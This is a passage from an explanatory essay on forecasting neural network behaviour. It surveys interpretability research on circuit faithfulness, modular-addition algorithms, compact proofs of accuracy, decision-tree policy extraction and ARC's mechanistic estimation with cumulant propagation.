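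They repeated the compression on larger models trained to continue Java code. The worst case was an attention head (one of the units that look up earlier symbols) that seemed to copy names from earlier in a function. With that head compressed, the model agreed with the original on 75% of repeated words in Java, and on as few as 61% in programming languages it had not seen. But agreement was not visibly lower on Java code with deeper nesting. The mismatch was largest where the network had to pick out one exact earlier item, and mild where several local clues pointed to the same answer.

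This happens because methods of this kind keep whatever varies most in the data that researchers use to build the simplification. They discard a feature that varies little in that data, even if the network depends on it elsewhere. Friedman and colleagues compare this with research on the retina, where scientists long used simple bars and grids as stimuli. Some retinal cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background, which static grids could not have revealed. Researchers could fit the simplification to novel data as well, but only by running the network on that data. The study used small models and simplified one component at a time. Friedman and colleagues suspect that simplifying a whole circuit at once would make the problem worse.

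### A known circuit on altered prompts

GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, identifies indirect objects using perhaps the best-studied circuit in any language model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The researchers who found the circuit described it as a three-step rule: find all the names, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

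Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, altered the prompt so that this rule should fail. Adding "Mary was happy" before the final clause makes both names occur twice, so the rule leaves no name to output. Adding "Mary sat on a bench" as well makes Mary the most repeated name, so a rule that removes the most repeated name would answer "John". They measured how strongly the full model, and the circuit on its own, favoured Mary. The odds below are converted from their averages. Faithfulness is the circuit's margin divided by the model's, with both margins on a logarithmic scale.

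| Prompt | Full model's odds for Mary | Circuit's odds for Mary | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33 to 1 | 23 to 1 | 0.895 |
| Mary twice | 8 to 1 | 15 to 1 | 1.285 |
| Mary three times | 3 to 1 | 24 to 1 | 2.586 |

The model kept giving the right answer where the rule predicted failure. The circuit did even better than the model, which is suspicious because the circuit is supposed to be part of the model.

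The cause was the way researchers test circuits. They isolate a circuit by replacing every signal outside it with an average value. Here, this stopped the second "Mary" from reaching the heads that detect repeated names, while the second "John" still got through. The isolated circuit therefore always suppressed John and answered Mary, because of a blocked signal that isn't blocked in the full model. Nobody could have noticed this on the original prompts, because they repeat only John.

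Nainani and colleagues then searched for the circuit afresh on each altered prompt. They found the same 26 components and all 110 of the original connections, plus 10 new connections for the first alteration and 20 for the second. They also found that the model did better when Mary's name came before John's, although the three-step rule doesn't mention order. Someone who knew the original circuit could therefore have correctly predicted which components the model would use. But the verbal rule led to the wrong prediction of the model's answer, and the isolated circuit greatly overstated the model's confidence. Knowing the components was not enough to predict how they would behave when two names compete for suppression.

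### Whether circuits transfer between prompts

One circuit tested on two altered prompts is a small sample, and Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran a broader test in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four simple tasks, for example by changing the number of people in a sentence or switching from active to passive voice. They looked for a separate circuit on each variant, then checked whether it still reproduced the model's behaviour on a related variant. Of 136 pairs across three models, circuits transferred in both directions in 43, in only one direction in 86, and in neither in 7, so about 63% of the transfers succeeded when each direction is counted separately.

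Some of the failures were large. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then answers a question about one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. But the loss followed a pattern, growing as the positions got further apart. And when the task was to complete a repeated sequence, circuits transferred both ways in all nine pairs. A forecaster could learn from results like these which descriptions to trust and how far beyond their original context they apply.

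Rai and colleagues' other finding is more worrying. When they mixed addition problems with the box task, the standard method returned a single circuit that did well on both, although the circuit for addition alone had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task. A circuit can therefore score well on the data used to find it and still contain two mechanisms, and the researcher may not know which one a new prompt will trigger.

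Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, draw the most pessimistic conclusion. They gave GPT-2 small the same grammatical task in different templates (sentence patterns with slots for words), and the circuits fell into two groups with almost no connections in common. They argue that because nobody can list every template, nobody can reliably predict what altering a circuit will do on templates outside the study. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, also found clusters of circuits in the indirect-object task. GPT-2's circuits depended on the order of the names, while those of Pythia-160M, another small model, depended on finer details of wording. Clusters are more encouraging for prediction than endless variety would be, because if a task has only a handful of mechanisms, a forecaster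 has to work out which one a new prompt will trigger.

Some of this apparent variety comes from the search methods. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the overlap between circuits on a scale from 0 to 1. Circuits from paraphrased prompts overlapped by 0.80 on average, and circuits from random resamples of the same data by only 0.56. A changed circuit is therefore weak evidence of a changed mechanism, because resampling the data changes the circuit more than rewording the prompts does. But not all of the variation is noise. Even when they computed the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small exactly instead of approximating it, the effect varied between inputs with a standard deviation often close to half its mean.

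Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) make this point most strongly in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used a copying task, in which a model that has seen "A B C D" and later sees "A B C" must continue with "D", and varied only how common the words were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits differed in their connections, but those found on rare words generally worked on common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They also built small transformers that used two different rules, and their tests detected the difference, so the result isn't just due to insensitive tests.

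This weakens Wu and colleagues' evidence more than Rai and colleagues'. Wu and colleagues tell circuits apart by comparing lists of connections, which is the kind of evidence that Makou and colleagues found misleading. Rai and colleagues checked whether circuits still worked on the other variant, and many didn't. The two results are compatible because swapping common words for rare ones doesn't change the structure of the problem, but asking about the eighth object instead of the first does.

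### Several explanations of one network

Even on familiar inputs, the evidence may fit more than one mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

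The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 different circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent readings as logic gates. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect ways to match one or the other to the network's units. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

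They raise a pragmatic reply themselves, that explanations need not be unique if they all predict well. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities and always give the same predictions. For a forecaster, rival explanations matter only where their forecasts differ. The two XOR formulas agree on all four possible inputs. Their forecasts differ if somebody damages the network, because only the first has a step that computes "A and B", which one could disable. Neither formula gives any forecast for an input of 0.5.

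Lee and colleagues describe a case closer to practice, a hypothetical translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active for all of them could represent "doctor" or "male", and it would take an unfamiliar sentence, such as one about a male nurse, to show which. Someone who finds one reading that fits and stops looking may miss the other. Someone who knows that both fit can at least identify the sentences on which they conflict and treat forecasts for those sentences as uncertain. It is unclear how common this problem is in large models, because nobody can enumerate their circuits, but it persisted in a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, whose last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

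### Networks that fall back on a constant

In some networks, behaviour becomes more predictable as inputs move further from the training data, although the argument so far suggests the opposite. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches. As the inputs became less familiar, the outputs moved towards a single value. This value was close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the best answer a network could give without using its input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that solution gives each class a probability of 10%.

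Each layer of a network multiplies its signal by weights and then adds fixed numbers called biases. Training tunes the weights to the directions in which signals from familiar inputs lie. Signals from unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions, so multiplying them by the weights gives smaller numbers, and the signal shrinks further with each layer. By the end, the biases largely determine the output. When Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero, so that only the biases determined the output, it was close to the optimal constant solution.

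A forecaster can calculate this constant from the training labels and the training objective, without examining the network's internals. In one experiment by Kang and colleagues, a model estimated the reward for each possible answer, which was 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best constant policy is to abstain. A forecaster can therefore predict that the model will tend to abstain on very strange inputs, and Kang and colleagues found that models trained this way did become more cautious.

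The tendency failed on adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool the network, and Kang and colleagues say that they can't yet characterise exactly when it holds. It concerns inputs with many dimensions, such as images, so it offers little guidance about a pole network with four. It is also a trend across whole datasets, so individual inputs may not follow it. And it doesn't cover novel inputs that a network handles well. Friedman and colleagues' bracket models solved new patterns almost perfectly instead of reverting to a constant. There may be a wide region where neither forecast is safe, between inputs near enough for the learned rule to work and inputs so far away that the biases determine the output.

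Later work extended the idea to language models. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that a model's answer to a question beyond its knowledge tends to resemble the answers it was trained to give to other such questions. The model tends to say "I don't know" if those training answers did, and to guess if they were confident guesses. To predict this default, a forecaster would have to identify the particular part of the training data it depends on.

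When a policy acts over many steps, a predictable output doesn't guarantee a predictable outcome. Suppose a network learns to steer a car by minimising its squared error against a human driver. The constant output that minimises this error is the driver's average steering angle, which is close to straight ahead. If the network reverts to that angle on a road unlike any in its training, a forecaster can predict roughly how it will steer, but must also know the road to predict where the car will end up.

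## The case for short descriptions of a policy's mechanism

The networks that fell back on a constant were predictable because they had largely stopped using their inputs. A network might instead keep using a rule it has learned, and that rule might be far shorter than the list of weights that implements it. This would be more useful, because anyone who knew the rule could work out the network's output on an untried input, just as someone who knows how to add can add two numbers they have never seen together.

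A network usually follows such a rule only approximately. As in the pole example, a forecast is then safe only where the gap between the rule's two highest-scoring outputs is too large for the network's deviation from the rule to change which output scores highest.

A network that had only memorised its training examples could not handle new ones, so a network that does well on new examples must have learned some regularity. That regularity may still be too long for a person to write down.

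### A network that adds by turning circles

The best-known example is from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with more than 200,000 weights to add modulo 113. Given two numbers from 0 to 112, the network had to output their sum, minus 113 if the sum was 113 or more. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,800, and soon answered all of these correctly while doing badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

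Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It does this on five circles at once. On a circle with frequency k, increasing a number by one moves it k/113 of a full turn. This network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The sum 60 + 70 is 130, which is 17 modulo 113. On the circle with frequency 14, the number 60 is 60 × 14 = 840 places round, where each place is 1/113 of a turn. Removing seven full turns, or 791 places, leaves 49. Likewise, 70 ends up at place 76. Adding 49 and 76 gives 125, or 12 after removing a full turn. The number 17 is also at place 12, since 17 × 14 = 238 = 2 × 113 + 12.

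The network then scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between its place and the place of the sum. The cosine is 1 if the two coincide and lower otherwise. One circle isn't enough, because a wrong answer can land almost on top of the right one. At frequency 14, the number 25 is only one place away from 17. The other circles separate them:

| Frequency | Place of 60 | Place of 70 | Place of the sum | Score of 17 | Score of 25 |
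|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 49 | 76 | 12 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 66 | 77 | 30 | 1 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 87 | 45 | 19 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 34 | 2 | 36 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 69 | 24 | 93 | 1 | −0.42 |

If the five circles count equally, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores 1.4. The next-highest scores after 17's are about 2.6, for 1 and 33. Each score depends only on how far a candidate is from the right answer, so the gap between the right answer and the next-highest score is the same for all 12,769 pairs.

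The network stores each place as a cosine and a sine, so it can't add angles directly. It uses the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. For frequency 14 in the example, this gives (−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884) = 0.786, which is the cosine of 12/113 of a turn.

This rule doesn't depend on which pairs were in the training data, so it predicts the right answer for every unseen pair, and roughly how high the network scores each wrong answer. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, across all pairs and all 113 candidate answers. The remaining 5% makes the network slightly worse. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula, the loss on unseen pairs (a measure of error that falls as the network assigns more probability to right answers) dropped from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Consistent with the rule,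 removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, while removing everything else improved it by 70%.

This is a weaker test of forecasting than it looks, because Nanda and colleagues had already run the network on all 12,769 pairs and used those runs to fit the formula. The unseen pairs were also a random sample of the same kind as the training pairs. The network cannot take numbers above 112 as input, so it cannot be tested on sums such as 200 + 300. However, the frequencies are visible in the weights alone, so a careful reader could have found much of the rule without running the network.

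### Different rules for the same task

Knowing the task would not have been enough to find the rule. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites research in which changing the training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found sparse frequencies in every network it examined, but a transformer concentrated 98.5% of the strength of its number representations in five frequencies, compared with about 75% for simpler networks without attention. It may be possible to predict which frequencies a network will use. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) concludes that frequencies compete within each neuron of a two-layer network, and that their strength and alignment at random initialization determine which one wins.

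Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that use the pizza algorithm, which averages the two points on each circle instead of adding their angles. If the points are on opposite sides of a circle, their average lies near the centre, where the signal is weak, so the pizza algorithm predicts low confidence for such pairs. The clock algorithm of Nanda and colleagues predicts equal confidence for all pairs.

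In a network thought to use the pizza algorithm, the pizza formula accounted for 86% of the variation in scores and the clock formula for 98%. The neurons also carried a weaker second frequency, usually double the first, which supported the right answer exactly where the pizza algorithm's averaging failed. A forecaster who had correctly identified only the main mechanism would have wrongly predicted low confidence in those cases.

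### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measure how much of a network's behaviour an explanation accounts for. They use the explanation to prove that the network's accuracy is at least some number. Better understanding should make the proof shorter or bring that number closer to the true accuracy.

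The test case was a small transformer that reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. Its single attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. With inputs of 5, 12, 38 and 40, the 40 gets about 12 times as much attention as the 38. With inputs of 39, 39, 39 and 40, the 40 gets only a little over half of the attention, so near ties leave the smallest margins.

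Each proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program computes a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights, and the argument proves that the bound holds whatever the weights are. A mistaken explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false. Where the explanation leaves something open, the program uses the worst case.

The simplest program runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, which gives the exact accuracy but uses no understanding. A better one exploits the fact that attention produces a weighted average. If the network is right on certain simplified inputs, containing only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, then it must also be right on the mixtures of them. A still shorter proof treats all numbers well below the largest as interchangeable. These are the averages over 151 networks that Gross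 and colleagues trained from different random starts:

| Method | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat much smaller numbers as interchangeable | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second method takes about four million times less computation than the first and guarantees an accuracy less than five percentage points lower. It leaves roughly 790,000 inputs undecided, although the network gets only about 13,000 wrong. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and tested the approach on 604 further networks that handled lists of other lengths. Shorter proofs used more of the explanation and usually guaranteed less. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

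The main obstacle was that small, unexplained errors accumulated. According to the explanation, attention to a number depends only on its size. This is very nearly true, because the component the explanation describes is about 620 times as large as the next one. But the attention comes from multiplying several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

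A simpler sum has the same problem. If 100 unrelated errors are each either +0.01 or −0.01, they mostly cancel and typically total about 0.1. Someone who can't rule out that they all have the same sign has to allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks the cancellation has no short explanation. They suggest it may be better to estimate what typically happens than to prove what must happen.

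### Later compact proofs

The neurons in the pizza networks approximate an integral, with each neuron supplying the area of one rectangle under a curve. Yip and colleagues used this to bound the error of the approximation without trying every pair of inputs. In their main network, the proven bounds ranged from 48% to 70% of the integral's typical size, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%, so the explanation supported a proof but left most of the accuracy unexplained.

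Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare rival explanations. Their networks had learned to combine permutations of five objects by finding the single reshuffle that has the same effect as two in succession. Earlier researchers had offered two accounts of how such networks work. Wu and colleagues proposed a third and built an idealised network that followed it exactly. Their program counted an input as correct only if the idealised network's margin was larger than any possible difference between its scores and the real network's.

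The researchers trained 100 networks. For 45 of them, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy in about a third of the time it took to run every input. For about half, it guaranteed almost nothing, and on inspection many of those networks did not work as the explanation described. A proof based on one of the earlier accounts guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network. Experiments that altered parts of a network and observed the effect had seemed to support that account, but they gave similar results on a network where it could not have been true. A poor guarantee is weaker evidence than a good one, since the proof itself may be badly written.

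So far people have had to write each proof by hand, which is impractical for large models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate a proof from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down the activations in many layers into a single list of features. On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the method gave informative bounds within individual layers but none for the whole model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead uses algorithms that search image models for circuits that provably agree with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs, including inputs that nobody has tried.

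### Extracting a decision tree from a policy

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) trained decision trees to copy networks that, unlike those above, act in an environment. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state. The paper's method, VIPER, builds on the training method DAgger, with the network as the expert and the tree as the imitator, but gives more weight to states in which a wrong action would lose more reward.

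The resulting trees can be small. For the Atari game Pong, a tree with 769 nodes achieved a perfect score, whereas DAgger without the weighting needed 7,967. In a version of pole balancing where the cart must also move right, three nodes were enough, one for a question and two for the possible actions.

Bastani and colleagues then tried to prove that a 31-node tree would never lose a simplified game of Pong, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle at the bottom of the screen. The tree had played perfectly in trials. They wrote the game's physics and the tree's choices as linear inequalities, and had a solver search for a starting state with the ball in the upper half of the screen from which it would not return there within 40 steps. If there is no such state, the ball always returns to the upper half, where the same argument applies again, so the tree never loses.

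The solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues tried two repairs, adding a question to the top of the tree and making the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that no counterexamples remained. The proof is a prediction about infinitely many starting states and games of any length, made without playing them.

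But the guarantee covers only the tree. The network didn't lose from the starting state that defeated the original tree, but Bastani and colleagues couldn't tell whether it would lose from another. The proof depends on the tree's own questions and actions, and the tree only approximates the network. Extending the proof to the network would require showing that the two policies act alike wherever a difference could matter, which means analysing the network itself. That can be far slower. In Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues measured how much a state could change before the policy's action did. This took under three seconds per state for the tree. For a neural network trained on the same game, the Reluplex verifier took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on each of four states, and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

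VIPER therefore makes behaviour predictable by replacing the policy, which solves the problem only for someone who is free to use the tree instead. (Researchers who study language models often read their explanations off simpler substitute networks too, and Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found substantial gaps between such substitutes and the originals.)

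The trees also get larger as tasks get harder. VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, while the network scored 4,189. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that one can always list the conditions behind a deep tree's action, but people can't do the computation themselves. Even the proof for the three-node pole-balancing tree covered only the first ten steps and used simplified physics.

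### When there may be no short rule

Modular addition, finding the largest number and simplified Pong all have short solutions that a programmer could write down, but training may not find a short solution even when one exists. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models with 6 billion to 70 billion parameters answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found that the models used what they call a bag of heuristics, rather than the method children learn at school or a memorised table of answers.

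Each heuristic is a neuron that responds to a simple numerical pattern and slightly raises the scores of answers that fit it. One neuron in Llama3-8B, for example, responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. Suppose other neurons raise the scores of answers ending in 8, and others raise the scores of answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 meets all three conditions, so it gets the highest score.

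Nikankin and colleagues picked out the 3,200 most important neurons in the later layers of Llama3-8B for each of the four arithmetic operations, and matched 91% of them to at least one simple pattern. Disabling all the neurons that matched one pattern lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on other problems.

This description is much shorter than eight billion weights, but it is a poor basis for exact predictions. Predicting the model's answer to a new sum would require adding up the effects of thousands of neurons, which is close to running those layers. One also can't tell from the list of heuristics when the model will be wrong. Nikankin and colleagues found that more heuristic neurons applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, although they had suspected that errors occur where too few heuristics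 apply. Total support for the correct answer was slightly lower on the sums it got wrong. Whether the model errs depends on the exact strengths of many small effects, which a short description leaves out.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, generalises the objection in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If an explanation that short could capture the model, he argues, a much smaller model could probably have done the same job. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton's remark that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem long ago. Compression may preserve the general pattern, but it loses the unusual cases, which Hendrycks thinks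 are often the dangerous ones.

He also cites the field's record. Google DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performs one task, and the components they found did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

The argument from size is weaker than it sounds, because the number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how short its best description is. At four bytes per weight, the network that adds modulo 113 takes up about 900 kilobytes, yet its rule fits on a few lines. A much smaller program could do the same job, as Hendrycks would expect, but training produced the large network. Bastani and colleagues cite a likely reason, that large networks are easier to train even when a smaller model could represent the same behaviour. Hinton's point is harder to answer, because the known successes come from tasks that people could already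 program. Nobody has found a short and complete rule for recognising pedestrians or continuing any text, and there may not be one.

### What a partial description can predict

Predicting one property of a policy doesn't require a complete description of its mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues could not summarise all of a model's arithmetic, but they could tell from the numbers in a sum which neurons mattered for it. Disabling those neurons did much more damage than disabling the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not apply. Gross and colleagues guaranteed 95% accuracy with an explanation that left many details open. Hendrycks accepts that studying a complex system at a higher level is often enough to predict what it does. He would describe a model by patterns of activity across many neurons instead of by individual neurons and circuits, so he disagrees with mechanistic researchers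 partly about which short description to look for.

Unusual cases are still difficult, but a short description doesn't have to hide them. The solver found the tree's weakness at the edge of the screen because the tree was simple enough to check completely. In a compact proof, every input the explanation doesn't settle counts as an error, so the guarantee already allows for exceptions. Both methods require either a strict limit on how much the description can differ from the policy, or using the description as the policy. Nobody has such a limit for a whole large language model.

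A description that is right on 95% of inputs can support a forecast of average performance on inputs like those used to check it, but not a forecast that the model will never do something, because the exception could be among the other 5%.

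## Estimating behaviour from the weights alone

An explanation of a network has to be short if a person is going to read it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, instead wants explanations for an algorithm to use, which could be as long as the network's list of weights and make no sense to any human. The algorithm would use the weights and the explanation to estimate quantities such as how often the network fails on some range of inputs. ARC thinks this should be at least as accurate as running the network on sampled inputs, for the same amount of computation.

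ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an invented example in which a program checks a policy's outputs for catastrophes. Someone who studies both finds that the program reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, so the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this by running the policy would take roughly 10¹⁸ inputs. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate how often each holds from about a million inputs and multiply the results, which takes about three million inputs in total.

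This shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. If one rare feature of the input triggered all three, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A useful explanation must therefore cover how the parts of a network are related as well as what each part does.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's conjecture, the matching sampling principle, uses the accuracy of sampling as its standard. Averaging N randomly drawn outputs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the outputs divided by N. For example, if a network outputs 1 on half of its inputs and 0 on the rest, the variance is 0.25. After 10,000 runs, the expected squared error is 0.000025, so the average is typically off by about 0.005. ARC writes ε² for 1/N, so 10,000 runs correspond to ε = 0.01.

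According to the principle, every network design M has an estimator G, and every setting θ of its weights has an explanation π, such that

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].

Here c and x are two parts of the input, E_c and E_x are averages over random values of each, and Var_x is the variance as x changes while c stays fixed. The left side is the estimator's average squared error, and the right side is the error sampling would have after 1/ε² runs. The estimator can take at most about as long as those runs would, and the explanation can be at most about as long as the list of weights.

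The input includes a context, c, because without it the explanation could contain the answer and the estimator could copy it. For the pole network, c might be the length of the pole and x the starting state, so that each length has its own average. If 100 binary digits specify the length, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lengths. An explanation of the permitted size couldn't list an answer for each, so it has to contain something about how the network works.

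The principle is compatible with computational irreducibility, because the estimator always gets at least as much time as one run. It concerns questions about many inputs, which would otherwise take many runs to answer. ARC claims only that the estimator can match sampling in the worst case, but expects it to do far better on networks with a lot of internal structure, which should include trained ones.

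### What makes an estimate mechanistic

The estimator must also be mechanistic, a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must deduce the average from the network's structure, without assuming that the inputs tested are representative of the rest. Suppose a network takes 30-bit inputs, a crude argument from its structure gives an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, whereas a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2³⁰, or about one ten-millionth. It would change the estimate only for the 100 tested inputs, because nothing deduced from the structure implies that the others are similar.

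One reason for the ban on generalising from tested inputs is that some policies behave differently on untested ones. A few of Li and colleagues' bracket models, for instance, used a shortcut on novel strings that their behaviour on familiar strings did not reveal. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer (2026) extends the ban to a network's components. If the activations of two neurons rise and fall together on 100 inputs, a mechanistic estimator may not assume that they do so in general. It may still choose at random which inputs or parts to examine, as long as it draws no conclusion about the others.

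A mechanistic estimator can sometimes run the network. ARC describes a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a crude estimate would be 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If the outputs were unrelated coin tosses, a gap that large would not arise by chance over 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, so it must have a cause. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 502 of their 1,024 combinations. Given an explanation that only these ten bits matter, the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer with about a tenth of the runs that sampling needs. If it has time for only 512, it can assume that half of the remaining combinations output 1 and still do slightly better than sampling.

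ARC argues that an estimator that uses knowledge of the structure should never do worse than sampling inputs at random. This claim is hard to test, because whenever an estimator does worse than sampling, one can say that its explanation was incomplete.

### Finding the explanation

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". In this version, every training procedure should have a companion procedure that builds up the explanation as the network changes and takes about as long as the training does. If the two cost the same, this would double the cost of a model, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

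Winer gives a reason to watch training as well as study the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code that they couldn't learn by running it. If somebody scrambled a network this way, no analysis of its weights could help, but an observer who had seen the structure form might still have a record of it. ARC's long-term plan therefore requires the history of how training produced the weights, as well as the weights themselves.

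Winer acknowledges that ARC has no full account of what kinds of structure there are or how to write them down. When he wrote, ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial case of this kind. He says continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

### Cumulant propagation

ARC has made more progress on networks with random weights, which have no learned structure to explain. Its main method, cumulant propagation, follows a whole distribution of inputs through the network at once.

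Take a single neuron that reads two inputs with weights 0.6 and −0.8 and then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The inputs vary independently, and each follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian quantities is also Gaussian, so the sum that enters the ReLU has mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. If a Gaussian quantity has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its average after a ReLU is

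μ × Φ(μ/σ) + σ × φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it. Here μ is 0 and σ is 1, so the average is φ(0), or 0.399. This took no runs at all, whereas an average over 10,000 sampled inputs would typically be off by about 0.006.

The next layer is harder because a ReLU's output is no longer Gaussian. Suppose a second neuron is just like the first but takes two other inputs. A third neuron subtracts the second's output from the first's and applies its own ReLU. The first two outputs each have variance 0.341, so their difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If the difference were Gaussian, the formula would give an average output of 0.329 for the third neuron, but the true average is 0.282. The formula overestimates it because the difference is exactly zero a quarter of the time, when both of the first two neurons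 output zero, and has longer tails than a Gaussian.

Cumulants are numbers that measure such departures. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. All higher ones are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so their size shows how far a distribution is from Gaussian. In the example, the difference is symmetrical, so its third cumulant is zero. Including the fourth lowers the estimate from 0.329 to 0.313, which removes about a third of the error.

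The full method works through the network layer by layer:

1. Write down the cumulants of the inputs. If the inputs are independent and follow the standard bell curve, every variance is 1 and every other cumulant is 0.
2. Calculate the cumulants of each neuron's weighted sum from those of the layer before. This step adds no error of its own.
3. Estimate the cumulants after the ReLU, using a series that approximates it and stopping after a few terms.
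4. Repeat the second and third steps for every layer, and report the mean of the output.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes this general pattern as alternating between deduction, which carries out one step of a computation exactly, and projection, which simplifies the result to keep it from growing too large. The error comes from the projections, which in cumulant propagation discard all cumulants above a chosen order K. Each additional order takes much more computation than the last, because a layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, about 33,000 different variances and covariances, and about 2.8 million different third-order cumulants.

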